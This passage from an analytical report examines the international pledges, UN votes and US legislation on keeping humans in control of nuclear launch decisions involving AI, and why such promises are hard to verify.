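| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Probably |
| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

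### The United Nations votes

In 2025 Mexico took the question to the UN General Assembly. In the resulting non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they put those policies into practice.

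It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Their known reasons are reported mainly in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
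| Russia | Against | The resolution was premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Not reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other NPT nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run and disclose theirs |
| India | Abstained | Not reported |

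In an earlier committee vote, Argentina and Burundi had voted no alongside the same six nuclear-armed states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

The three governments behind the 2022 paper opposed a resolution on human control, even though the Assembly cited the British, French and American commitments with approval. The resolution went further than their own promises, covering whole command systems and asking governments to publish policies and report on them. The United States probably also had a broader objection. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general. The delegation feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, though the United States had supported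 a similar text a year earlier.

Russia's delegate also objected, more substantively, that governments share no definition of artificial intelligence or human control, so any commitment could be interpreted differently (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The objection is correct, though it suits a state that dislikes outside scrutiny. Australia, which voted for the resolution, would also have liked it to say more about AI's possible benefits, but thought that pressure for human control and openness about doctrine was worthwhile.

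At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### What Russia and the others have promised

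Russia has not adopted the American, British and French wording or made a joint statement like the one by Biden and Xi. In December 2024 it told the UN that it regarded human control of weapons with AI as "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. Its report to the 2026 NPT review conference describes strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. That would seem to rule out a launch by software alone. It is less clear how such oversight fits with Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker would reportedly decide whether to launch after losing contact with those leaders.

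In a November 2025 white paper, China called human control of weapons essential "to prevent unauthorized actions". This reason fits the Communist Party's concern with keeping warheads away from commanders. Pakistan endorsed the 2022 language at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and has urged all nuclear states to accept human control. India's foreign secretary gave a one-sentence assurance of human control in February 2026. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea, and North Korean law instead provides for an automatic strike.

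The Trump administration renewed the American promise in its report to the NPT conference, which said the United States would "in all cases" retain a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording rules out exceptions, but it drops the Biden administration's reference to "all actions critical" to those decisions. One official somewhere in the warning process might therefore satisfy it. The change may just be loose drafting.

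The conference did not fill the gaps in these promises. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account included a reference to keeping AI "always under human control".

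The most specific account came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the understanding, including that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI would not be autonomous for "major military actions". He didn't single out nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would be a major military action.

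Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that none of this appeared in any written statement released after the talks. The exact terms matter because "involved" is weaker than "in control". A person who is only on the loop is still involved. Without a written text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word, and later officials may not know what their predecessors agreed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them a chance to put the agreement in writing.

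### American law

Congress made a similar promise about "positive human actions" in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section applies only after the president has decided, so it does not prevent a decision based on a faulty AI assessment. It states a policy but sets no penalty. It is the only American law in the Arms Control Association's list of commitments.

A ban on spending would be firmer, because officials can't lawfully spend money on something Congress has forbidden them to fund. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed banning spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Their bill lapsed when that Congress ended. More recently, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed rules for overseeing AI in military operations more generally. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy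 group, supports her effort and wants any new law to preserve human-in-the-loop requirements. As of early December 2026, Slotkin's proposal does not appear to have become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

Even a ban on automatic launch would leave the president's sole authority untouched.

### What the promises leave out

The pledges barely cover the software that interprets warnings and proposes responses. An Arms Control Association brief pointed out in 2024 that the main international initiatives did not adequately address AI decision-support tools. The 2022 wording comes closest to covering them, but the governments behind it have never published a list of the actions they consider critical.

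This lets a government keep its promise and still adopt AI widely. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. This use of AI is compatible with every promise the United States has made about human control.

The pledges also include no inspections or penalties. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A treaty would settle the wording and make breaking it more politically damaging, but governments would still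 need a way to check whether a rival had complied.

### Why human control is hard to inspect

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted large objects such as missiles, which are difficult to hide by the hundred. A program that can send a launch order takes up almost no space, and its owner can copy it, switch it off during an inspection or replace it the day after.

Inspectors would also have to prove that no part of the system could launch without a particular person, which is harder than showing that the person sits at one console. By one estimate, the American command system has about 250 parts. If one contained a hidden automatic trigger and inspectors examined 50 parts at random, they would have a 20 percent chance of examining that one, and they might not recognise the trigger. They also couldn't choose a part that the owner hadn't declared.

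Cryptography could help inspectors a little. A state could give its rival a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a program's code. Any change to the code would almost certainly change the hash, so inspectors could later confirm, without reading the code, that the program was the one declared. They would not learn what the program did, whether the computer still ran it after they left, or whether another program could send the same order. Every routine update would also change the hash.

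A state has good reasons to refuse closer inspection. Inspectors might learn how to disable or deceive the software, and a rival that knew which officers could act after the leader's death could target them too.

Even with full access to the code, inspectors could not tell whether an officer checks the screen's recommendations or approves them all, because the two look the same on paper. To find out, they would have to watch crews handle false warnings, which few governments would let a rival see.

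*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that governments recognise how hard AI restrictions are to verify, and manage the risks through self-imposed limits.

### What a government could still show

Publishing a doctrine is the easiest step. A country's own officers and legislators can learn the rules from it, and they may object if a later leader breaks them. But it is weak evidence for a rival, because a cheating government could publish the same document. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rival is 80 percent sure a state keeps a person in control. If 90 percent of honest states and 80 percent of cheating ones would publish a doctrine, seeing one should raise the rival's confidence only to about 82 percent. A successful demonstration that 90 percent of honest states but only 20 percent of cheating ones could give should raise it to about 95 percent.

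Exercises might come closer to that. A state could invite observers to a drill in which a command post loses contact with the leader, and let them watch the crews wait and try other channels. Crews who had never practised this would find it hard to fake, though a government could stage one good drill and keep a different plan for war. States also watch each other's exercises uninvited, and might learn more from activity they were not meant to see than from a drill staged for them.

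States can exchange safety practices without revealing how their launch systems work. Officials could compare methods for testing AI warning tools, training crews to doubt them, or carrying out fail-safe reviews. Each side would benefit if the other made fewer mistakes, which gives both a reason to share honestly. But the exchange would show only that a rival knew good practice, not that the rival followed it.

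An incident channel like the one announced in September 2026 would be most useful when something had gone wrong. After a fault like the one in June 1980, a prompt message could keep the other side from mistaking precautions for preparations for war. The message alone would not prove the sender's intent, since a state about to attack might send the same one. Regular use for small incidents would give each government a record to help it judge the next incident.

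### Comparing the promise with a physical delay

A promise to keep warheads away from missiles is easier to check because breaking it involves work that outsiders might see.

| | A person authorises every launch | Warheads stay apart from missiles |
|---|---|---|
| How a state breaks the promise | Changes software or standing orders | Moves warheads and mounts them |
| Time this takes | Possibly seconds | Hours to days, or longer for a whole force |
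| What outsiders might notice | Probably nothing | Convoys, open silos, activity at depots |
| What the other side's cheating does to a state that complies | Raises the risk of a mistaken attack on it | May also leave its weapons unready when the cheater strikes |

The traces are far from complete, as the uncertainty over China's silos shows. On-site inspectors could settle such doubts if both governments let them in. Detection can also set off a race to re-alert, because a state that sees its rival mounting warheads may start mounting its own.

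The last row of the table matters most for whether a state should keep its word to a cheat. Suppose that two rivals each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of launching by mistake with a person in control, and a 0.5 percent chance with automatic launch. These numbers, again invented, give the following combined risks:

| | Rival keeps a person in control | Rival automates secretly |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps a person in control | 0.2% | 0.6% |
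| State automates | 0.6% | 1.0% |

A state that keeps a person in control of its own weapons lowers the combined risk by 0.4 percentage points, whatever its rival does. The rival's cheating is dangerous, but copying it only adds a second source of error. If the rival's system would answer any launch automatically, the state has even more reason to avoid launching by mistake.

A promise of human authorisation can survive with much weaker verification than a promise to delay launches, because a state does not have to trust its rival to benefit from keeping it. If a rival secretly breaks a delay agreement by keeping its missiles ready, it can attack while the other side's are unusable. Secretly automating its retaliation would give it no comparable ability to strike first.

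An exception is a state that fears an attack on its leaders. It might accept a higher risk of launching by mistake if automatic launch would deter such an attack. In the example, if accidental and deliberate war are equally bad, automation would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.4 percentage points. That is unlikely for a state with submarines at sea and several ways to send them orders. It is less far-fetched for a state with a few exposed command posts, whose leader may also care more about deterring his own death than about preventing an accident. A rival's preparations for a strike on the leadership would change this calculation far more than a broken promise, which would have little effect.

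### Whether the promise costs anything

Sceptics think governments gave up nothing by making these pledges. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were unlikely anyway, and national leaders would be especially unwilling to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The historical record mostly supports this view, since even Soviet commanders who feared an American first strike appear to have rejected automatic launch.

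But automatic launch has had serious supporters, from Soviet engineers to Lowther and McGiffin. A pledge made while nobody important wants to break it could still make such a system harder to propose later. The pledge would also be awkward for a state that wanted to coerce others with automatic launch, because the state would have to announce the system for the threat to work, and so admit to breaking its word.

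The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) published a different defence, that human control is a modest but significant starting point for wider arms control talks between the United States and China. The channel and dialogue announced in 2026 give this view some support, though talks about AI have not yet led to limits on nuclear forces. An easy promise can also let leaders claim progress while avoiding harder subjects, such as alert levels or interference with warning systems.

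A pledge that also covered warning and advice would demand more of governments, which would have to decide which judgements software may not make and perhaps turn down tools that their commanders want. The three Western nuclear powers complained that the UN resolution ignored the benefits of those tools, which suggests they already see this trade-off.
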